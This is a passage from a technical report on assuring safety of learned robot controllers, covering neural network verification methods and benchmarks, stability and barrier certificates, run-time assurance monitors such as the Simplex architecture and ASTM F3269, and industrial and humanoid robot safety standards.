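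The prototype's control system used conventional navigation software, so the experiment did not test the agent against a learned policy. The agent also reads the same laser scan as the navigation software, and a fault in that scan could mislead both, which is why Anderson and Dennis had asked for an independent sensor. The proof covers only the decision to stop. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels five centimetres in a tenth of a second, so whether it stops in time depends on its brakes and speed. Benjumea and colleagues recommend the design for bounded, structured places with well-defined hazards. They say it does not verify sensor processing, communication between the robot's software modules or the safety of the whole system.

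## Prove properties of the trained network

The verification hubs proved properties of the program around a neural network and left the network itself to tests, monitors and physical limits. Other researchers wanted proofs about the network. A frozen network is a formula whose weights are all known, so a computer can analyze it without anyone understanding what the weights mean.

If this works, it repairs part of the trace chain, because an assessor can check the finished network against a requirement for every input the requirement covers.

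### From one input to a whole region

A proof covers a whole region of inputs, while a test shows what the network does with only one. The engineer defines the region, X, and a set of safe outputs, S. A verification tool then searches for an input x in X for which the network's output, f(x), falls outside S. If it finds one, the engineer has a counterexample to replay and study. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in X, even if there are infinitely many. The tool may also run out of time before it can do either.

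A very small network shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose a robot has two sensor readings, a and b, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes a steering correction:

y = relu(2a − b) − relu(a + b)

The relu function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The engineer wants to prove that the correction always stays between -1.8 and 1.8.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges through the network one step at a time. Since 2a − b lies between −1 and 2, its relu lies between 0 and 2. The sum a + b lies between 0 and 2, so relu doesn't change it. Subtracting the second range from the first puts y between −2 and 2, so the method fails to prove the limit. The limit does hold, because the true range of y is −1.5 to 1. The method's range is too wide because it ignores that both terms depend on the same a and b. For y to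 reach −2, both readings would have to be 1, but then the first term is also 1 and y is −1.

Better tools keep a and b in the calculation and trap each relu between two straight lines. The second relu never receives a negative number, so it is simply a + b. The first receives u = 2a − b, which runs from −1 to 2. Over that range relu(u) stays below the line ⅔(u + 1) and above any line su whose slope s is between 0 and 1. Substituting these lines gives:

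- Upper bound: y ≤ ⅔(2a − b + 1) − (a + b) = ⅓a − (5/3)b + ⅔, which is largest at a = 1 and b = 0, where it equals 1.
- Lower bound: y ≥ s(2a − b) − (a + b) = (2s − 1)a − (s + 1)b, which depends on the slope.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound | Proves the limit of 1.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −2 | 2 | no |
| Straight lines, s = 0 or s = 1 | −2 | 1 | no |
| Straight lines, s = ½ | −1.5 | 1 | yes |

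With a slope of one half, the variable a drops out of the lower bound and leaves −1.5b, which is at least −1.5. Much of the progress in this field has come from programs that search for good slopes.

Where straight-line bounds are still too loose, a tool can split the problem into cases. If 2a − b is positive or zero, y equals a − 2b, and a is at least half of b, so y is at least −1.5b. If 2a − b is negative, y equals −(a + b), and a is less than half of b, which gives the same limit. One relu makes two cases, but 300 relus could make 2³⁰⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Practical tools split only where their bounds are too loose, and drop a case as soon as its bounds settle it.

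### The collision-avoidance study of 2017

Katz and colleagues applied their method to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, too much to fit comfortably in certified avionics. They trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs in six layers. It took five inputs (the distance and angle to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the two speeds) and scored five actions: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side.

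Testers had earlier run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, because their inputs vary continuously and a fault could lie between any two tested points. They tried to prove ten properties, of which these are typical:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
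| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | proved | 11 hours |
| With ample vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| With ample vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |

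The counterexample to the last property was an input on which the network's output differed from the lookup table's, and the developers planned to retrain the network. But when 35 networks broke the rule about the worst score, the researchers decided that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks had a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder was far away. The engineers therefore had to correct the property and could leave the networks unchanged.

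Every property in the study concerned a single decision. Katz and colleagues left for later work the question of whether two aircraft following a sequence of such decisions would avoid each other. The conditions were also unusually favourable. The inputs were five physical quantities, so "directly ahead" could be expressed as ranges of numbers, and the lookup table supplied correct answers to compare with the network's.

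### What the tools of 2025 and 2026 can handle

Researchers now compare their tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Work that took days can now be done in an afternoon, though some of the gain comes from improvements in hardware since 2017.

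The winner in 2025, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds, optimised slopes and case splitting on a graphics processor. Its results on five benchmarks show how uneven the progress is:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Region covered by each query | Queries settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | ranges of five physical quantities | 186 of 186 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | changes to between one pixel value and all 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
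| Object recognition for an indoor robot | 0.5 to 7.4 million | tiny movements of the camera | 99 of 100 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel value | 125 of 200 |
| Drone controller with a stability certificate | 275 | bands of the drone's possible states | 80 of 80 |

The number of parameters doesn't determine the outcome by itself. The transformers are far smaller than the image classifier, but their arithmetic is harder to bound than a ReLU, and the organisers of that benchmark had removed the easy queries. The size of the region matters just as much. For the indoor robot, a typical region allows the camera to move by a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by 0.00025 degrees. A mobile robot's camera moves more than that whenever the robot rolls over a joint in the floor.

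Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the networks become less accurate. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes such classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. One network classified 84% of the test images correctly, and for 66% of the test images α,β-CROWN could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 in the pixel values would alter the correct answer. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for a similar network were 57% and 35%, and an accuracy of 57% is too low for a classifier that controls a robot.

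In 2026 α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. The runner-up, vibecheck, settled 3,108. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in about two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, so building a strong verifier no longer takes years of specialist work.

An assessor who relies on such a tool also has to consider whether its results are correct. The 2025 competition included 50 queries that the organisers knew had a hard-to-find counterexample. Two tools, NeuralSAT and CORA, wrongly reported proofs for 12 and 18 of them, respectively. Rounding causes a less obvious problem. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one computer but not on another, because the two rounded intermediate results differently. One remedy is for a tool to write out its proof step by step so that a much simpler program can check it. Ladner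 and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition, which does not yet require it.

### Certificates for a robot in motion

A robot's action changes its next input, so proving a property of one output is rarely enough to show whether the robot is safe. Control engineers already had a way to reason about behavior over time, and researchers have adapted it to learned controllers.

A Lyapunov function gives every state of a machine a number, V, like the height of a ball in a bowl. V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If the controller makes V fall at every step from every state where V is below some level, the machine can never leave that region and keeps moving towards the target. For a hovering drone, V could measure how far it is from level, motionless flight.

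A barrier certificate proves that a robot stays out of danger, rather than that it reaches a target. It assigns each state a number, B, chosen so that every state with B at or above zero is safe. The engineer must then prove that from any such state, the controller's next action keeps B at or above zero. Suppose a robot is approaching a person who is standing still, and it can brake at 2 metres per second squared. At speed v it needs v²/4 metres to stop, so at distance d a suitable barrier is B = d − v²/4. Half a metre from the person and moving at 1 metre per second, the robot has B = 0.25 and doesn't need to brake yet. At 1.4 metres per second, B is 0.01 and it must brake at once. Even an opaque controller can meet this condition if it always brakes in time.

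Both certificates turn a claim about the whole future into a claim about one step from every state in a region, the kind of claim network verifiers can check. Engineers combine the controller, a model of the machine's motion and the certificate into one larger network and run the verifier on it. The certificate can itself be a trained network, and engineers don't have to trust its training because the verifier checks the result. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial that introduces control engineers to the leading verifier for this purpose.

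So far the machines are simple. One benchmark in the 2025 competition contained certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables, such as positions and speeds. α,β-CROWN proved six of the benchmark's 12 queries and refuted the other six. For the drone controller it proved 68 queries and refuted 12. The drone moved only in a vertical plane, and the researchers had replaced its equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them. The proofs therefore hold for an approximation of an idealised drone. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, a position and a speed for each joint, not counting any camera input.

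One way round the checking problem is to build the certificate into the learning. Kumar and Prakash (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a robot arm that learns how stiff to be at each moment of a movement. Varying the stiffness is useful around people but risky, since an arm that stiffens too fast can gain energy and become unstable. For motion in one direction, with stiffness K, damping D and inertia H, a known result guarantees stability if some positive constant c satisfies two conditions throughout the movement:

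- D ≥ cH
- (rate of change of K) + c × (rate of change of D) ≤ 2cK

For example, if c is 1 per second and damping is constant, an arm with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre may stiffen by at most 200 newtons per metre each second.

Reinforcement learning normally tries random variations, and some of them would break these conditions. Kumar and Prakash have the algorithm choose a number s and set the damping to cH + s². A square is never negative, so the first condition holds whatever the algorithm tries. They treat the stiffness in a similar way. When the motors would otherwise exceed their limits, a scaling factor between 0 and 1 shrinks the adjustable part of the gains. Every trial during learning is therefore stable, and so is the final policy. They also prove that the arm's distance from its planned path stays bounded if the errors in their model of the arm are bounded.

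They tested the method in simulation and on a Franka Research 3, a seven-joint arm that handed a stationery organiser to a seated person while its controller ran 1,000 times a second. Most work on network proofs includes no tests on real hardware next to a person. But the policy was a parameterised path with a schedule of stiffness and damping, which is much simpler than a neural network that reads camera images. The certificate also covers how the arm follows its path but not where the path goes, so a stable arm can still follow a path that passes through someone's hand.

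### Writing down what to prove

Faster tools do not help an engineer who cannot state the property to be proved. Much of the research on image networks concerns local robustness, which is easy to state. A network is robust at an image x if it gives the same answer for every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most a small number δ. This definition applies to any image because it does not refer to what the image shows.

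Robustness to small image changes is a weak requirement because the network's output only has to stay the same, not be correct. A network that overlooks a person in an image and in every slightly altered copy meets it. A proof of robustness for an image of a standing person also gives no information about an image of a kneeling person, because the two images differ by large amounts in thousands of pixels.

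"Handle the object safely" has no such formula. A grip gentle enough for a glass would drop a bag of cement, and whether it is safe to let go depends on whether someone has taken hold. Engineers could write force limits for a list of objects, but the robot would then need to recognise each object, and they would have to specify which images show which object. Nobody can define the set of images that contain a person by inequalities on pixel values, which is why engineers train networks to find people.

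Formal languages can express more than robustness. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe signal temporal logic, which adds measured quantities and time limits to the kind of notation that the hubs used for their rover. The rule for a warehouse robot might become:

□[0, 60] (distance < 2 → ◇[0, 0.5] speed ≤ 0.25)

A formal specification might require that, at every moment of the next 60 seconds, if a person is within two metres, the robot's speed must fall to 0.25 metres per second or less within half a second. The timing is exact and a computer can check it, but someone has to supply a function that calculates each quantity, including distance, from the state of the system. A simulator can provide the exact distance, while on the real robot it usually comes from another trained network, which again raises the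 question of whether that network can detect a kneeling person.

One reply is to describe images through a second network that generates them. In one competition benchmark, a controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Researchers fed the controller images from a generator with four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the appearance of the scene. An engineer can then state a property over ranges of position and heading, as in ACAS Xu, and the proof covers every image the generator can produce within those ranges. It doesn't cover rain if the generator never learned to produce rain. Assessors therefore have to trust the generator's training data instead of the controller's.

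Another reply is to compare two runs of a network without specifying the right answer for either. For example, moving a person closer should never make the robot go faster. Such comparisons suit learned policies well, since reinforcement learning has no list of correct speeds either. The competition's original specification format could not express these comparisons directly. A new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows them, along with properties that involve several networks, and every benchmark in the 2026 main track provided it.

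Defenders of network proofs also point out that a partial specification can be useful. The ACAS Xu properties covered only a small part of what the system does, but checking one of them still exposed a fault. Proofs are more valuable when the right output depends on the situation, as with an intruder directly ahead, than when the output only has to stay within a fixed limit. A programmer can keep a steering correction below 1.8 by adding a line of ordinary code that cuts off anything larger, which takes far less work than a proof.

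The replies about network size are less convincing for the newest robots. Developers can keep the policy small and feed it a few physical quantities, but that leaves the perception network unproved. Some tools offer statistical guarantees for larger networks, but these are weaker evidence than proofs. The largest network in either competition had 138 million parameters, while vision-language-action models often have billions. These models also take instructions in ordinary language, and no one has a useful description of the safe region for such instructions.

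### What a regulator can use a proof for

Aviation authorities already accept mathematical proof for conventional software. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, explains how formal analysis can replace some tests. For trained networks, the work that most directly involves a regulator is *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023), a joint report by EASA and Collins Aerospace. Collins also supplied the competition with a benchmark of three networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor data. In 2025, six of the seven tools settled all 62 of its queries. The queries covered three properties: whether the estimate stays steady when readings shift by 5 to 40%, whether it moves in the right direction as readings change, and whether it stays in an expected range.

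Collins wants such proofs to help show that a network has no unintended functions. This is a sensible target, because traceability and structural coverage cannot reveal such functions in a network. A proof can rule out an unwanted behaviour only within the region it covers, so the developer still needs evidence that the region matches the operational domain. The proof also applies to the network as a formula, while the authority approves software on a particular processor, with its own rounding. The Collins networks support maintenance decisions and do not steer a vehicle.

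In the nuclear industry, a proof of local robustness would be the strongest form of the image analysis that RAIN's non-binding white paper recommends. In aviation, the standard for machine learning is still in draft, so a developer who wants credit for a network proof has to agree with the authority, for each project, on which objective the proof will satisfy and what other evidence is needed.

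## Guard the learned policy with a simple monitor

Proof tools cannot yet handle the networks that run many of the newest robots, and some control engineers would leave those networks unproved. They argue that if a small, conventionally written component can stop the robot before it does harm, an assessor can certify that component and needs to know much less about the learned policy. They call this run-time assurance because the checking happens while the robot operates. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority, so that it acts only while the safety assumptions hold, rather than making the controller fully verifiable.

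One of the best-known successes of this kind of monitor involved a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) recounts how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed data on the aircraft's position, the terrain and how sharply the aircraft could climb, but it didn't need a model of the pilot.

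### How the guard works

The learned policy is the untrusted controller, which reads the sensors and issues a command. A run-time monitor checks the robot's state, and often the command too, against a set of limits. A switching rule then determines whether the policy's command goes to the motors or a backup controller takes over. The backup does something simple, such as braking in a straight line.

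The limits alone are not enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but no controller can save it. The monitor therefore has to keep the robot in recoverable states, from which the backup can still respect every limit. If A is the set of allowed states and φ(t; x) is the state that the robot reaches after t seconds under the backup, starting from x, then x is recoverable when:

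φ(t; x) is in A for every t ≥ 0

The switching rule predicts the state that the policy's command would produce one step later and passes the command only if that state is recoverable. Suppose a warehouse robot drives towards a rack at 1 metre per second, can brake at 2 metres per second squared and checks its position ten times a second. It needs 0.25 metres to stop.

| Distance to the rack now | Distance after one more step at full speed | Can it still stop from there? | Command used |
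|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m | 0.40 m | yes | policy |
| 0.40 m | 0.30 m | yes | policy |
| 0.30 m | 0.20 m | no | backup |

The robot brakes at 0.30 metres and stops 5 centimetres from the rack. A monitor that checked only the present state would have allowed the command at 0.30 metres, and braking a tenth of a second later would have been too late.

The safety proof covers one step at a time, as with a barrier certificate. The rule passes a command only if it leads to another recoverable state, and the backup by definition keeps the robot in recoverable states. A robot that starts in a recoverable state therefore never leaves the set of recoverable states, whatever the policy does. The proof does not depend on the policy's size, training or weights, but it assumes that the sensors are right and that the robot moves as the model predicts.

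Engineers can calculate the set of recoverable states in advance and store it, or have the robot simulate its backup on every cycle. Checking a stored set takes little computing power, but the set is hard to calculate for a machine with many joints, and engineers often settle for one much smaller than the true set. Simulation works better for complex machines and changing surroundings, but its predictions become less reliable the further ahead they extend. Auto GCAS uses simulation to project the path of its pull-up manoeuvre, and starts the manoeuvre when that path, plus a buffer, would meet the terrain.

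### From software upgrades to an aircraft standard

Engineers developed this arrangement, the Simplex architecture, before anyone planned to fly a neural network with it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) cites a paper from the 1998 American Control Conference on upgrading control systems safely while they run. An operator could install a new controller without first proving it correct, because a trusted one could take over. *GURU* (2026) credits the pattern to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha and traces its use in flight control and spacecraft.

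The standards organisation ASTM International turned it into a standard for drones, F3269, in 2017. The current text, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), applies to any "complex function" that has not gone through the usual aerospace assurance, and lists machine learning as an example. An FAA employee joined Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues from universities and industry in explaining the reasoning behind the revision.

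ASTM adds an input manager to the monitor, switch and backup. It checks incoming data for impossible values and compares independent measurements. The backup may use only data that have passed through the input manager. The designer must also account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery.

The most demanding rule concerns coverage. The designer works out the conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour, and the conditions in which at least one backup can keep the aircraft safe. The guard covers only the overlap:

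coverage = (conditions the monitors handle) ∩ (conditions the backups handle)

The designer must ensure that the system operates only inside this region. If the monitor works at night but the backup needs daylight to land the drone, the designer cannot rely on the guard at night.

The guard's parts must meet the assurance level the safety assessment requires. People write these parts, so tracing requirements to code, testing, and measuring structural coverage all work for them. ASTM presents run-time assurance as an alternative or an addition to assurance during design. In 2021 it also acknowledged that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with such functions, so a company that followed F3269 still had to persuade the authority.

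### Tests with defective networks

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded some of the most direct tests of this idea on learned components through its Assured Autonomy programme. One team, led by Collins Aerospace, worked with Boeing on an aircraft that used a neural network to taxi. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes separate monitors based on inertial sensors, vision and GPS. A selector combined their outputs, and the system let the aircraft continue, slowed it or stopped it.

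The engineers then simulated a defect in the network. According to the programme's website, Assured Autonomy, the guarded aircraft stayed safe despite defects in the learned component. This is good evidence that the switch works when the network fails in a way the engineers expected. It gives little indication of how often the guard would miss a fault nobody had planned. An aircraft on the ground also has the easiest backup, which is to stop.

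The team then worked on collision avoidance in the air, where the aircraft cannot stop. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a setup with a Boeing test aircraft and a second aircraft acting as the intruder. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each produced an avoidance plan. The guard predicted the paths of both aircraft, assessed the plans and chose between them. The scenarios included a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network.

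The researchers also used a proof tool to confirm that the collision-avoidance network always turned the aircraft away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They found, however, that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. An engineer could retrain the network to remove that behaviour, but the guard is meant to protect against similar faults that no one has found.

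### A protective distance for a robot arm

On a factory floor, the same reasoning gives a minimum distance between the robot arm and a person. Suppose a learned policy moves the arm at 1.0 metre per second and a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second. The monitor and brakes take 0.1 seconds to react. The arm then takes another 0.3 seconds to stop, travelling 0.15 metres. The engineer adds a margin of 0.2 metres for errors in the measured positions and for a hand reaching ahead of the body.

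| What uses up the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| The person keeps walking until the arm has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| The arm keeps moving before the brakes act | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| The arm brakes | measured | 0.15 |
| Margins | chosen | 0.20 |
| **Protective distance** | | **1.09** |

The monitor must trigger the stop before the person comes closer than 1.09 metres. Most of that distance allows for the person, who keeps moving while the arm brakes. An engineer who counted only the arm's 0.25 metres of travel would set the limit far too close.

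The calculation does not depend on the policy's goal. An assessor can time the reaction, measure the stop with the heaviest load and check the arithmetic. If the developer retrains the policy, the 1.09-metre distance stays valid as long as the arm stays within its speed limit and carries no more than the tested load. Slower sensing increases the distance by 0.26 metres for each extra tenth of a second of reaction time, so a camera system that took 0.3 seconds to detect a person would increase it to 1.61 metres.

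### When the monitor relies on learned perception

All of this assumes that the monitor has the person's location. A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever reflects its beam, and the monitor can treat every object as a person. Auto GCAS relies on a stored terrain map, and in Boeing's collision-avoidance tests the intruder broadcast its position by radio, so none of these guards had to recognise anything in an image.

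Many robots need more than a simple monitor. A delivery robot on a pavement has to pass close to walls but keep away from children, so its monitor must tell them apart, usually with another neural network. The monitor was supposed to spare the assessor from having to judge whether a neural network is safe, but the assessor must now do that for the monitor itself.

*Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) shows what the evidence looks like in such a case. It describes a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that uses cameras to detect other traffic. The researchers tested the system in realistic visual simulations, running it on the same hardware they used in flight, and then for about 80 hours at two outdoor sites, where it performed much as it had in simulation. This is a serious effort for a research project, but Hobbs and colleagues put the usual limit for catastrophic failures in commercial aviation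 at about one in a billion flight hours. Even without a failure, 80 hours is far too short to show that a system meets that limit.

One response is to rely less on the network and monitor its outputs at run time. *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Pasareanu, 2024) replaces the perception network in the analysis with a simple description of the errors it might make. A model checker then derives the conditions that the network's outputs must satisfy for the whole system to be safe, and monitors check the outputs against those conditions. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) reports NASA research on run-time monitoring for a camera network that keeps an unmanned aircraft on the runway's centre line.

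These methods work best when a wrong output is implausible. An aircraft cannot jump three metres sideways between two images, so a monitor can reject a position estimate that implies such a jump. But a network that misses a kneeling person steadily reports an empty floor, which is plausible, so neither a range check nor a comparison with the previous image will catch the error. Only a different kind of sensor is likely to help.

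The arithmetic also depends on independence. Suppose a policy steers its robot into danger once in 100 hours, and the monitor fails in one of every 10,000 such emergencies. If the failures are independent, an accident happens about once in a million hours. But if low sunlight both causes the policy's mistake and blinds the monitor, the monitor may fail in most of the emergencies that sunlight causes, and multiplying the two rates no longer gives the accident rate. *GURU* notes that the nuclear industry already treats faults shared by identical copies of software as its main common-cause concern, and that its established defence is to use different designs.

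Even if the failures are independent, a million hours is only a thousandth of the aviation figure. ASTM therefore advises designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poor complex function, so the policy still has to be fairly good even though it doesn't have to be certified.

### False alarms and lost performance

A guard that stops the robot too readily can make it useless. If the arm in the example ran at half speed with the same brakes, it would need only about 0.69 metres of protective distance. The developer must therefore choose between a fast arm that stops whenever someone walks past and a slow one that people can work beside. A better policy doesn't remove this choice, because the limit comes from the brakes, the sensors and the person's walking speed.

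False alarms can also lead people to disable the protection. During a study of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. Its developers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. In 1995 they had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up at the last moment they found comfortable. They used the results to set a threshold of 1.5 seconds, so that the system would act only after an alert pilot would have pulled up. A factory safety engineer could hardly use the same ranking, because avoiding interference with a robot arm's operator does little for a worker beside the arm.

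Engineers have found ways to recover some of the lost performance. A filter based on barrier certificates can make the smallest change to the policy's command that keeps the robot recoverable, instead of braking hard. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) return control to the neural network once the danger has passed and retrain it on the episode, so that it should need fewer interventions. They applied this to a ground rover among obstacles and to an artificial pancreas. Retraining in service suits a research rover better than a certified product, though the guard limits the harm a bad update could do.

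### Harms that have no boundary

A monitor, like a network proof, needs a limit that someone can write down, such as one on speed, distance, force or position. A monitor that checks only these limits would not stop a care robot from handing someone the wrong tablets, or an arm from gently passing someone a knife blade-first.

Hazard analysis can make the list of limits more complete. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) started from the accidents they wanted to prevent to identify safety constraints for an autopilot trained by reinforcement learning. The network flew in formation while the guard prevented collisions and kept the aircraft inside a virtual fence. Both constraints are geometric, which is typical of the field. Where the harm depends on what an object is or what a person wants, the developer can sometimes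 add a written check, such as a barcode scan before the robot hands over medicine. Without such a check, the guard provides no evidence that the robot will avoid the harm, so the evidence has to come from the policy itself.

### When there is no safe fallback

Stopping is a good backup for a warehouse carrier but not for a car in the fast lane. Some legged robots fall over when they lose power. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its backup might be to circle in clear air. A spacecraft's might be an orbit that never crosses a neighbouring spacecraft's.

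A backup can also cause the injury. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, describe a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. The perception system had misread the situation, and the car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. Pulling over is a sensible response to most faults, but it was unsafe here because a person was in the way. Choosing the right backup therefore depended on the same perception system that had failed.

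Two limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues consider an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a virtual fence. One research design deals with the most critical threat first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft may cross the fence while it climbs. A single system that considers both threats can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

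Using several backups in a fixed order of priority helps with this, and ASTM requires such an order when a design has more than one backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement to verify the backup controller in advance. Instead, a guard checks each proposed recovery as the machine runs. If the backup fails to find a new safe plan, the machine follows the last one that passed the check. In the paper's case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding, although the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. Dropping the advance verification allows much more capable backups, but the machine still has to start with a safe plan. Where none exists, F3269's coverage rule rightly bars the system from relying on its guard to justify operating there.

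### Why so little had to change

Run-time assurance carried over to learned policies more easily than the other older methods did because it never depended on how the controller was built. ASTM's worked example treats a licensed pilot as the unassured function because a licence doesn't account for every way a person can fail. Replacing the pilot with a neural network doesn't change the monitor, the switch or the proof.

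This approach can also be used with policies that most aviation guidance leaves out. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), written to help the FAA, excludes reinforcement learning, as does the draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory put controllers trained by reinforcement learning under run-time assurance and demonstrated them on drones.

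Updates also become easier, because nobody has to trace a change through the weights. The developer can replace the policy and keep the proof, provided the new policy can't alter the guard or the physical facts it relies on. The 2021 edition of F3269 says it allows upgrades after certification with fewer changes to the approval. In principle, a monitor would even permit a policy that learns in service, which the other approaches forbid or advise against.

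The guard adds testing, as well as hardware and software that can fail. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise against using one where a simple controller could do the whole job. Developers of learned policies seldom have that option, because they usually turned to learning when no simple controller was good enough.

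## Industrial and humanoid robots: can learned control stay outside the safety function?

For most factory robots, the safe fallback is to stop. A typical industrial arm works inside a fence with a switch on the gate, and opening the gate stops the arm regardless of the program it is running. An assessor therefore checks the switch, the wiring and the brakes, and has little reason to read the program.

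The gate circuit is a safety function. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will apply to such machines from 20 January 2027. It requires a gate of this kind to prevent dangerous movement from starting while the gate is open, and to trigger a stop when someone opens it. If a person could reach the arm before it comes to rest, the gate must also stay locked until the danger has passed. A broken or missing part must stop the machine or keep it from starting. As with a run-time monitor, the evidence for the gate stays valid if a neural network replaces the written program.

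Keeping learned control outside the safety function let the machine safety field avoid the question of learned policies for a long time. This approach works as long as a stopped machine is safe and stopping it can prevent the harm in question. Legged robots do not meet the first condition, and robots in people's homes often do not meet the second.

### What ISO 10218 and ISO 13482 cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current edition of ISO 10218-1, the main safety standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. The European version, CEN's *EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), replaces an edition from 2011. ISO (2025) treats the robot as an incomplete machine because an arm can't do its job without a tool and a task, and many of the hazards depend on both. The second part of the standard covers the finished application.

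Part 1 requires the maker to identify the significant hazards and design the robot to reduce them. Its requirements cover mechanical strength, the robot's ability to hold its position, protection against unexpected start-up, operating modes, stopping and other safety functions, and how the maker verifies and validates them. It applies to robots in factories and other industrial workplaces, but not to medical robots, consumer products or service robots that the public can reach. It does not distinguish between programmed and learned movement, so a learned policy for a factory arm is subject to the same requirements as a written program.

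ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, which share a room with the people they serve and so cannot be fenced off. Its 2014 edition already lists wrong autonomous decisions among the hazards makers must address. ISO has been revising the standard, and IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) describes the proposed text as covering hazard identification, risk assessment and different scenarios of use. The proposal sets no limits, test methods or means of enforcement, and Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher, argues that it therefore fails to address the complexities of people and robots working together.

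The complaint about enforcement is a little unfair, because enforcement is a job for governments. The lack of limits and tests matters more. Without them, an assessor can confirm that the maker considered the risk of a wrong decision but has no agreed way to tell whether the robot is safe enough.

### Why switching off a legged robot is dangerous

An arm bolted to the floor can hold still with its brakes on and its motors off, but a robot standing on two legs needs constant small corrections to keep its balance and falls when they stop. In the ASTM presentation *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather ranks stability as the main safety concern for humanoids and notes that no current standard fully addresses the risks of dynamic balance.

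Some invented figures show how little time there is. Suppose a humanoid is 1.7 metres tall, weighs 70 kilograms and has its centre of mass 0.9 metres above its ankles. It is leaning by 2 degrees when its power goes off. If it topples like a rigid pole with all its weight at that height, its lean at first grows as:

lean after t seconds ≈ 2° × cosh(t/τ), where τ = √(0.9/9.81) ≈ 0.30 seconds

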